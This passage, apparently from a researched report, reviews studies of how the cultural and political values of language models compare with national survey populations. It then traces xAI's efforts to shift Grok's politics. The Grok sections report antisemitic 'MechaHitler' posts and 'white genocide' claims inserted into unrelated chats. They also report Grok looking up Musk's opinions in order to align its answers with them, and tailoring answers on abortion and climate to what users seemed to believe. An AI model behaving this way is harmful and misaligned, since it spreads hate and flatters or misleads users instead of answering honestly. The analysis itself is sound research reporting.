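Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared distributions of answers rather than averages. Their test, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international polls. They compared the probability that one of Anthropic's models gave to each option with the share of each country's respondents who chose it. The similarity score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical proportions.

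The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers were also far more concentrated on one option than those of any population. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave a strong economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose the economy.

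Asking the model how someone from a given country would answer made its answers more like those of that country's respondents, but the answers sometimes relied on stereotypes. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 73.9% of the time. Only about 31% of Russians did, the same share as among Americans.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). All five models were on the self-expression side of the map. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

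The researchers then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in each country. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance to the assigned country from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance to Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36. But it didn't help for 29% of countries, and the distance to Finland grew to 2.43. The Jordan result shows that GPT-4o's default position isn't simply due to ignorance of how Jordanians answer. *The Culture Within* (2026) found something similar inside Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, where countries with similar survey answers also tended to have similar internal representations (correlations of 0.28 to 0.52).

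All of OpenAI's models come from one American company, so these results couldn't separate the company's influence from that of the shared web text.

### Where Chinese models land

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models from several countries the same ten questions in English. Ten models answered enough questions to be assigned a position, and all ten were on the self-expression side. The distances in this table are calculated from the coordinates in the paper.

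| Model | Developer's country | Horizontal | Vertical | Distance from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 | 2.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 4.21 |

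A developer's nationality explains very little of the distances between models. Two of the Chinese models were closer to GPT-4o than the smaller version of GPT-4o was. The two Qwen models, which differ mainly in size, were 4.8 units apart, further than GPT-4o was from Jordan in the earlier study.

The models' exact positions are not very reliable, though. In 42% of model-question pairs, answers varied more when the question was repeated and reworded than they did between models. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral's model by up to 2.4 units. But non-neutral tones tended to push models further towards self-expression, so the models' ranking is less certain than their shared lean in that direction.

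The Economist ran a larger test in June 2026, with 25 recent models. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash both fell beyond Sweden on the map, the country with the strongest self-expression values. Talkie, trained only on text from before 1931, was the only model outside the map's right half. Grok's answers supported personal freedom as strongly as other models' did but were much more traditional on religion, according to *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes the magazine at length.

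Four of the models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested, including GPT-4o, always gave homosexuality the maximum score of 10. A Swede who gives a 10 is also above the Swedish average on that question, so being "beyond Sweden" is less radical than it sounds.

Secular answers are also poor evidence of Western influence on a Chinese model. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* reports that a DeepSeek model was the most secular in the test, but also that Japan is the most secular country on the map. The horizontal axis is more informative here, and the Chinese models were on the same side of it as the American ones.

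### Chinese models against Chinese respondents

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models the World Values Survey's 19 questions on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex are justifiable, and compared the answers with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. They also gave them a 36-item questionnaire on moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. Each model took both surveys 20 times under each condition.

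Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers first standardised each respondent's and each model's answers. They then calculated a similarity score that works like a correlation. A score of 1 means a person and a model ranked and spaced the items exactly alike, and 0 means no relationship.

All the models were more similar to Americans. The gap averaged about 0.30 across the 19 survey questions and was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. This calculation excludes five models, including GPT-4o and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, because they always refused to answer some questions, such as the one on abortion.

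A few questions accounted for much of the gap. Models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. The Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones, which is hard to explain as something a Chinese company or official wanted.

The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence because its Chinese respondents disagreed so much with one another that their average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. But the models leaned towards Americans much more strongly than that, mainly on the questions about care, meaning the avoidance of harm. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the models score higher on care because companies everywhere train them to be harmless. They also suspect that the large share of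 English text on the web plays a part, but the companies disclose too little for anyone to check.

Other studies do find national differences. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models put autonomy first while Chinese models favour harmony. Chinese models can differ from Western ones in this way and still be closer overall to Americans than to Chinese people. The differences also don't always match the developers' countries. A researcher interviewed in Smith School of Business' *the culture clash with AI bots* found in February 2025 that Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek all stressed following rules, while other chatbots stressed self-direction.

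On sexuality, family and personal freedom, Chinese models answer much like Western models and very differently from Chinese respondents. That doesn't extend to questions on which the Chinese state takes a position. In The Economist's test, the Chinese model strongly rejected the statement that Taiwan is a sovereign state. There is no evidence that Alibaba or DeepSeek tried to make their models answer like an average Chinese person on casual sex, so the result can't show that such an attempt would have failed.

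### Models built for India and the Arab world

Some developers have tried to build models for a particular culture. The makers of Nanda, a Hindi model, want it to "usher in a culturally-aware AI era". Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models built for Indian users with six general ones.

None of the twelve models fell in the same quarter of the map as India. With ordinary English prompts, the United States was closer to India than any of the Indian models was. Part of that distance may come from comparing a model's extreme answers with a national average. But on 94 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which Indians and Americans differ, no model leaned significantly towards India, and three of the Indian models leaned significantly towards the United States.

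One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 30% of respondents called it very good and 17% very bad. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. That is closer to the American result, where 63% chose "very bad", but still much more one-sided.

Sarvam's developer built the model by further training one of Mistral's. The French original was closer to India on the map than the Indian version, and it scored slightly higher on a quiz about Indian customs (81% against 79%). Further training on Indian languages therefore doesn't necessarily bring a model's values closer to India's. It's less clear how hard the developer tried to change those values, because this kind of training mostly aims at fluency, which is also what developers usually test.

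There is less evidence on Arabic models. Nguyen and Ahmad included AceGPT, whose developers trained it further on Arabic text, but it always refused to answer the question on national pride, so it has no position on the map. When they substituted a neutral value for the missing answer as an illustration, AceGPT's nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe. AceGPT may not be typical, because the two Arab models in the biography test by Buyl and colleagues differed from Western ones.

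### Does the language of the question matter?

Asking a chatbot a question in another language changes its answers, but doesn't reliably make them resemble those of that language's speakers. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Even in Russian, their model's answers were closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians.

In the study by Haslett and colleagues, matching the language to the respondents' nationality raised similarity on the survey questions by 0.042. Switching from English to Chinese therefore moves a model about 0.04 closer to Chinese respondents and about 0.04 further from Americans, which closes roughly a quarter of the gap. Telling the model that it is Chinese has nearly the same effect. Both effects are considerably larger than that of the developer's location, but even combined they leave the models closer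 to Americans.

The Indian models moved about 18% closer to India on the map when questioned in Hindi. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the models had moved towards the United States, which also happened to bring them closer to India.

In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. This is compatible with the findings above. For example, if every model rated homosexuality at 9 in English and 7 in Chinese, while Chinese respondents averaged 3, language would explain all of the variation in the models' answers, but the models would still be far from the respondents. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found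 much the same with one model in several languages. Its answers varied by language but did not reproduce the moral differences between countries.

Russia may be an exception. The Russian news report *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* (Герцен) describes research in which the domestic models GigaChat and YandexGPT reproduced the Russian context more accurately than other models, although the language of the question mattered more than the choice of model. However, a model can reproduce a country's context accurately without sharing its people's values.

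### From survey answers to advice

Few people ask chatbots survey questions such as how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. People's answers to such questions correlate with how they behave, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a language model. Forced-choice questions may also exclude the answer a model would give in its own words. When Durmus and colleagues let a model answer the question about unmarried sex freely, it replied that the answer depends on the situation and that an AI system has no personal beliefs.

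The chatbots' answers to The Economist's open questions only sometimes reflected their survey positions. Asked whether children should learn that gender identity can differ from biological sex, Grok rejected "contested ideological claims", which fits its more traditional place on the map. ChatGPT generally agreed with the idea. Claude set out the arguments and took no side, so a user asking that question would see little of any position a survey had assigned to it.

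Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indian participants to write short texts, including essays about a favourite food and festival. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions as they typed from GPT-4o or the Indian model Sarvam-M. Suggestions from both models made the writing more Western or more exoticised, as if for a foreign reader, and Sarvam-M was no better than GPT-4o. This fits the survey results, in which neither kind of model matched Indian values.

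The experiment doesn't show that survey scores predict behaviour, because it covered only two models and its essay topics were mostly about customs, not moral questions. Testing this properly would require both survey positions and records of the advice given for many models. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to collect the advice data. It presents models with situations based on the ten survey questions and converts the probability of each choice to the survey's scale, which places each model on the same map without asking it what it values.

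## What xAI changed in Grok, 2023 to 2026

xAI has left an unusually full public record of trying to change its chatbot's politics. Much of it consists of Elon Musk's own posts on X, the social network where Grok also answers users in public. The rest comes from instructions that xAI published, documents that reporters saw, and guesses based on Grok's behaviour.

### Neutral, truth-seeking or anti-woke

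Musk founded xAI in March 2023. A month later he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI's programmers were "training the AI to lie", and promised "a maximum truth-seeking AI" even if it offended people. X's paying subscribers got Grok that December. Oremus reports in *Elon Musk promised an anti-'woke' chatbot. It's not going as planned* that within two weeks some were complaining that it was too liberal. Grok answered "yes" when a user asked whether trans women are real women, endorsed diversity programmes, and told an anti-vaccine influencer that vaccines do not cause autism.

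Musk blamed the internet text that Grok had learned from, which he called "overrun with woke nonsense". In response to a chart of Rozado's test results that showed Grok on the left, Musk said the chart was exaggerated, but that xAI was taking "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". Rozado agreed that Grok had scored nearer the centre on some of his other tests. Musk and X didn't answer when the Washington Post asked what the action was, so it's unclear which layer xAI changed in 2023, if any.

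Being "truth-seeking", being "politically neutral" and satisfying right-wing subscribers are three different aims. The answer about vaccines was correct, so a developer that cared only about truth would not have changed it.

### xAI's case against its rivals

Musk's claim that rival chatbots lean left has good support, including most of the questionnaires and writing tests described above. Rozado got broadly similar results from Grok and ChatGPT in 2023, and thought that training on similar web text could explain this. Researchers also point to training that encourages "kind and fair" answers, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*. If these are the causes, a company that does nothing to correct the lean will release a left-leaning chatbot, and pushing it to the right could bring it closer to the centre.

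Rivals' adjustments to their systems have also gone wrong. Axios' *Musk's thumb on history's scale* (2025) mentions AI-generated images of Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazis, which followed apparent efforts by Google and Meta to correct for a lack of diversity in their image data. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* reports Musk's argument that political correctness could make AI "deadly" by undermining its ability to seek the truth.

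But Musk often treats a left lean, measured against American parties, as a factual error, which it isn't necessarily. In June 2025 Grok wrote that right-wing attacks account for most deadly political incidents. It cited Reuters and the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, and added that biased reporting may skew perceptions and that definitions of violence vary. Gizmodo's *Elon says he's working to fix Grok after AI disagrees with him* reports that Musk called this "objectively false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". He gave no figures. After Grok used material from Media Matters, a progressive watchdog that he was suing, Musk also told it, "You are being updated this week", and called its sourcing "terrible", according to Musk Watch, a newsletter critical of him.

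### Instructions for the people who rate answers

The evidence about post-training comes mainly from documents that Business Insider described in February 2025. Snoswell reports that, besides the warnings about "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", the onboarding documents for xAI's tutors said Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. Built In, which also relies on Business Insider, adds that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

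The first two rules would fit in OpenAI's Model Spec, but the instruction about progressive topics directs scrutiny at one side. If Grok's left-leaning and right-leaning answers contain the same number of faults but tutors look twice as hard at the left-leaning ones, they will find and mark down more faults there. Training on their ratings will then push Grok to the right, even if every correction is fair.

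The documents are good evidence of what xAI told its tutors but much weaker evidence of how those instructions affected Grok. The effect depends on how many ratings the tutors made under these rules and how much weight xAI gave those ratings in training.

### Plans to rewrite the training text

On 21 June 2025 Musk announced a more ambitious plan to have Grok 3.5, which he said he might rename Grok 4, "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" by adding missing information and deleting errors. xAI would then retrain on the result. Musk argued that any model trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage".

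He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, meaning statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Many of the replies were false. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios found examples of Holocaust denial.

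It isn't publicly known whether xAI carried out the rewriting or used the replies. A rewritten corpus is unlikely to have influenced Grok 4, because xAI released it on 9 July, only 18 days after Musk announced the plan. Rumman Chowdhury heads the AI group Humane Intelligence and worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her. She told Axios that changing the training data would be fairly expensive, but that she wouldn't put it past xAI to try.

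The plan is also partly circular, because it relies on Grok to identify errors when Musk's complaint was that Grok had absorbed the wrong views from the web. Unless xAI first changed the model by other means, the rewriting could preserve much of the lean that Musk wanted to remove. The plan also seems to conflict with Musk's statement, reported by Snoswell, that xAI removes text written by language models from its training data for quality control.

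### The system prompt in 2025

Outsiders know most about the system prompt, partly because Grok would usually repeat its instructions to anyone who asked. The wording in this table comes from Czopek; Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*; The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*; and posts by the programmer Simon Willison, including Willison (2025) on Grok's antisemitic posts in July.

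| Date in 2025 | Instruction | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| February | "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" | Users saw it in Grok's reasoning, and an xAI engineer confirmed a change |
| 14 May | "a specific response on a political topic" | xAI described the change without giving its wording |
| May | Don't automatically defer to mainstream authority or media | Press report |
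| Early July | Treat subjective views from the media as biased, and "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" | xAI published it |
| 7 July | "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | xAI quoted it after the antisemitic posts |
| 11 July | "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" | Press report |
| 15 July | Base answers on "independent analysis", not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI | xAI published it |

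The February instruction affected answers about who spreads the most misinformation on X. It told Grok to disregard evidence against two people, rather than giving it an opinion to express. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and said that Musk wasn't involved. xAI reversed the change. *Grok Grok*, a post on LessWrong, places the instruction among several blunt responses by xAI after Grok 3 had "turned out rather woke and extremely anti-Trump and anti-Musk".

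In May, Grok spent several hours inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt and didn't name the person responsible. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Musk often shares similar claims about South Africa, which led to speculation about his role, but this evidence is only circumstantial. Grok also supplied what it presented as the text of the instruction, but Platformer warns against relying on it because chatbots make things up.

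In one of these answers, to a question about a baseball pitcher's pay, Grok called the claim of genocide "highly debated" but added that South African courts and officials had described it as "imagined". In that case, the instruction affected the subject of the answer more than its conclusion.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI said staff had changed the prompts without approval in both February and May. The two changes show how easily someone inside the company could alter Grok's political answers, but they are poor evidence of what the company as a whole intended.

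The July changes are better evidence of intent. Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", and the new instructions appeared in the published prompt within days. The May wording required Grok to avoid deferring automatically to the media, but the stronger July wording required it to assume that subjective views from the media were biased. Grok could make politically incorrect claims, provided they were "well substantiated".

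### What caused the antisemitic posts

On 8 July Grok linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism, named Hitler as the best person to deal with it, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies on X that evening. Snoswell thought the new published instructions were likely key factors in Grok's behaviour. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses.

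xAI blamed different instructions. It explained that an update late on 7 July had accidentally added old, discarded lines to the prompt of the bot that replies on X, and that they stayed active for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. xAI had looked for the cause with *ablations*, in which engineers remove parts of a system to see whether the problem disappears. It identified three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people, another told it to reflect a post's tone and context, and the last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, xAI concluded, they made Grok repeat the hatred in a thread instead of rejecting it. The company also described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by the conservative outlet TheBlaze in *Grok issues a formal apology*.

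The timing fits this account, but the published instructions were active during the same hours and could have contributed. Outsiders also couldn't check the explanation against xAI's published prompts. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people didn't appear in the history of those prompts. xAI updated the published collection by hand, so it could omit instructions that were in use. And if the lines were old, as xAI maintained, someone at the company must have written them earlier.

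xAI removed the old code and, for a time, the permission to be politically incorrect. Willison was surprised to find the same permission in the separate prompt for Grok 4, the new model. On 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed such answers, according to The Decoder. A New York Times test, summarised in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), found that the updates up to 11 July had moved answers to the right on more than half its questions.

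On 12 July, Musk complained that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both extremes. He wrote that several hours of work on the system prompt hadn't solved the problem, and he blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", which was essentially his explanation from 2023. He also promised that a new foundation model, V7, would be much better. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes the post. His explanation is plausible, but a few hours of editing prompts is a very limited test, and it can't show whether a lean came from web text or from xAI's own post-training.

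### Searching for Musk's opinion

Soon after the release of Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". When the researcher Jeremy Howard ran a similar test, Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions*.

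Willison didn't think xAI had told Grok to follow Musk's views, and he considered the behaviour probably unintended. Grok repeated its system prompt when he asked, and the prompt didn't mention Musk. For controversial questions, it instructed Grok to search for sources representing all sides. The instructions for the search tool, which Grok also displayed, didn't mention Musk either. Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, so when a question asked for its own opinion, it searched for Musk's.

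Grok's responses varied with small changes in wording, which supports Willison's explanation. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ignored the one-word limit and produced a long comparison of both sides. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". A fixed instruction to consult Musk on controversial topics would probably have produced more consistent searches. However, Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line of Grok's reasoning that is harder to dismiss: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." The model might have inferred that it should align with Musk or learned it during post-training, and its visible reasoning doesn't show which.

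xAI's explanation of 15 July closely matched Willison's. The company wrote that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. A related fault arose when users asked for its surname. Grok has none, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme.

xAI corrected both faults by editing the system prompt. Besides the line about independent analysis, Willison (2025) found an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, and to rely on its "own knowledge and values" instead. This could stop the searches without changing any political lean in the model. Once Grok stops looking up Musk's opinion, its answer depends more on what it learned in training, which was where Musk thought the trouble lay.

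### From "BASED" to the latest versions

In February 2026, the month SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk promoted the test version of Grok 4.20 as an alternative to "woke and sanctimonious" rivals. "Grok must win", he wrote, according to Newsmax (which calls the model Grok 4.2). He also described the model as "BASED", a slang term of approval that, according to Platformer, Musk uses to mean least compromised by liberal dogma.

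His evidence was screenshots comparing answers. Grok answered "No" when asked whether the United States was on stolen land and whether schools should teach critical race theory, a body of ideas about racism in law and institutions. It also called affirmative action racist. Fox News describes another comparison in which Grok answered "No" when asked whether President Trump is racist, while Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini wouldn't give a yes or no. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and gave "unfiltered, evidence-based answers". OpenAI responded by citing its Model Spec and its own tests of political bias.

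Screenshots chosen by a product's owner are weak evidence of its usual behaviour. A single reply may not be typical, since Grok 4 had given both "Israel" and "Palestine" as one-word answers to the same question. Musk presented the stolen-land question as proof that only Grok doesn't equivocate, but in his own screenshots ChatGPT and Claude disagreed with Grok rather than avoiding the question. ChatGPT's short answer was "yes", and Claude also ended on "yes".

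In the Washington Post's June 2026 test, the later Grok 4.3 took one side slightly less often than GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, but a much larger share of its answers were purely right-leaning. These results fit the direction of Musk's campaign better than they fit the claim that only Grok gives straight answers.

The campaign also changes what would count as success. A Grok that gave as many left-leaning as right-leaning answers would be close to the target if xAI wanted the neutrality that Musk promised in 2023, but only partway there if xAI wanted a chatbot that consistently gives the answers in his screenshots.

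Musk didn't say in his posts how xAI produced the answers he liked. He said that Grok 4.20 could "learn rapidly" and would improve every week, which could mean changes to the weights, the system prompt or both. xAI discloses little about some parts of training. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, from December 2025, found that the company gives some information about the role of users' data in training but doesn't address it directly.

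xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) presented it mainly as an advance in reasoning. By 10 November, Musk was discussing Grok 4.8, which had finished pretraining but had not been released, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* quotes him as writing that the model's example answers had needed "a lot of cleanup". Changing those answers could alter the model's politics, but Musk described the aim only as getting the data "mostly right".

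## Before-and-after tests of Grok

Musk's posts and xAI's published prompts show what the company tried to change in Grok, but not how much its answers changed. Comparing Grok with its earlier versions measures that better than comparing it with ChatGPT, because versions of Grok have far more in common with each other.

In the three-part model, subtracting one Grok score from another on the same issue cancels the shared component, whatever caused it. Suppose Grok scores +0.3 on business regulation in May and −0.2 in July. The drop of 0.5 could come from new weights, a new system prompt, different search results or measurement error. Researchers can narrow this down by changing only the system prompt. Any drop then comes from the prompt or from error, and repeating the questions makes error a less likely explanation. xAI made these tests much easier when it began publishing Grok's system prompts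 in May 2025.

### The New York Times replay

The New York Times reported a before-and-after test of Grok in September 2025. Its reporters used the programming interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. Each time, they added a system prompt that xAI had used on an earlier date, which recreated Grok's older behaviour, as The Decoder explains. The newspaper examined thousands of answers, according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), so the reporters probably asked each question many times.

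By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left, according to a passage on FlowingData that appears to be the newspaper's own wording. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also reports a leftward move on social issues. The prompts therefore seem to have widened the gap between Grok's economic and social answers, although The Decoder writes only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which would be true even if those answers hadn't changed.

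The overall count is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 41 answers, at least 21 moved in one direction and about 14 in the other. If each of those 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about three times in ten. The difference between topics is more informative, because random changes wouldn't usually move economic answers one way and social answers the other.

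Prompts written to please the right may have moved some answers to the left by making Grok blunter. An instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims mentions no party or policy, so a model that used to hedge on abortion might follow it by stating the left-leaning view it had learned in training. This is only a guess, but one of the newspaper's examples shows Grok going from hedging to taking a side. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the prompt of 16 May, saying that it lacked "neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

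That example also shows how a replay can differ from the public bot. In June, between those two dates, Grok had told a user on X that right-wing violence was deadlier, the answer that Musk called "objectively false". The user had asked a different question, and Grok cited news and government sources. A replay through the programming interface leaves out the X thread the public bot was answering, and may not reproduce its searches.

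Grok's answer on the number of genders also moved to the right. On 8 July the answer was "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it was two, and Grok called the earlier idea "subjective fluff". However, according to heise online, the first update after Grok's antisemitic posts moved its answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed this days later. If the 8 July answer came from that period, some of the later change was only a return to normal.

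The reporters may have tested more than one model, because xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of the period. Brookings describes the test as a comparison of the versions released in May and July, which could mean two different models. The Decoder says the reporters applied old prompts through the programming interface, which fits a single model better. If they did use a single model, the test is direct evidence that a few sentences of instructions were enough to shift many of Grok's political answers.

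### Grok without its public prompt

The newspaper also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without the public bot's instructions. On the same questions, this "Unprompted Grok" gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public bot's slant came from deliberate editorial choices.

This is good evidence that Grok's weights had no strong conservative lean in mid-2025. In the survey Westwood and his colleagues published in May 2025, Americans rated xAI's models' answers the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. But the Times's result doesn't show that xAI's training had no political effect. If web text and ordinary post-training alone would have put Grok well to the left of ChatGPT, and xAI's tutors pulled it back to ChatGPT's position, the Times would have seen the same similarity. "Neutral" is also relative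 here, since ChatGPT leaned left in most of the questionnaires and writing tests.

The finding helps explain why Musk found prompt editing so frustrating. xAI could add a sentence to the prompt and get a more conservative answer on taxes within hours, but the underlying model still had much the same lean as its rivals. That lean could still appear in answers to any question the instructions didn't clearly cover.

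In late 2025, Brookings researchers gave Grok the Political Compass with the same question wording that Rozado had used in 2024. They found that Grok had moved noticeably to the right, which no other mainstream chatbot had done, but they differed on the cause, attributing the shift mainly to fine-tuning. Their main example was Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok first named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called that answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning, and the next day Grok named low fertility rates instead.

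Training could produce such a change, but a new line in the prompt is a simpler explanation for an overnight correction. Brookings used the paid version of Grok, in which xAI's prompt was active, so its test can't separate the effects of the prompt from those of the weights. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 prompt that addresses questions like those in the quiz. When a subjective political question forces "a certain format or partisan response", the prompt lets Grok ignore the restriction and look for a non-partisan answer.

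Brookings' second quiz was Pew Research Center's political typology, which has 16 questions and sorts people into groups ranging from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". Grok came out as an "establishment liberal", which is still left of centre. It had moved to the right on the other questionnaire in the same round of testing, so this result also makes it less clear that Grok had moved to the right in general.

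### Did training change later versions?

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) provides better evidence about the weights. Timoneda ran the same conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, using the programming interface both times. In each conversation, a scripted user revealed a political identity over several messages, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Each of the five identities, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, had 50 conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), leaving out those in which Grok took no position.

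| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers) | 0.83 |

Grok 3 gave both liberals and conservatives the answers they seemed to want. Grok 4.3 still did this for conservatives but not for liberals, so Timoneda concludes that the newer version leans significantly more conservative. That conclusion depends mostly on the top row of the table. Grok 4.3's answers to moderate conservatives were less opposed to abortion than Grok 3's, and Grok 3's result for strong conservatives comes from only two answers.

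The two versions also differed in when they took a position. Grok 3 gave one in at most 8% of its replies to the question and the first follow-up, and after the second follow-up it gave one mainly to liberals. Grok 4.3 gave 34% of strongly liberal users a position in reply to the question, and by the second follow-up it had given one to 62% of moderate conservatives. If refusals count as 5, the midpoint, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72, and almost all of the change disappears.

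Timoneda's main experiment compared Grok 4.3 with five rival systems. While strongly liberal users were still explaining their views, Grok 4.3 argued back that abortion needs restrictions, and by their last message its replies averaged 3.49. A model that simply agrees with its users would not be expected to argue back like this, and none of the other five systems did. But when users revealed nothing about themselves, Grok 4.3 declined to take a position in 98% of its answers, so the study doesn't show a conservative default on abortion.

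Answers about climate change followed a similar pattern. On a scale where 10 means full agreement with the scientific consensus, Grok 4.3 scored 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing but 6.78 with strong sceptics. Four of the other five systems gave sceptics and believers almost identical answers. A questionnaire with no user profile would miss most of this behaviour.

Timoneda used the API, so the instructions for the bot on X probably didn't affect the results, and the difference between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 most likely comes from the weights. Grok 4.3 also gave ten purely right-leaning answers out of 30 in the Washington Post's test and mostly argued against a third legal gender in the Swedish one. Together, these results make it likely that training had shifted some of Grok's answers on social issues by mid-2026, which the prompts of July 2025 had largely failed to do.

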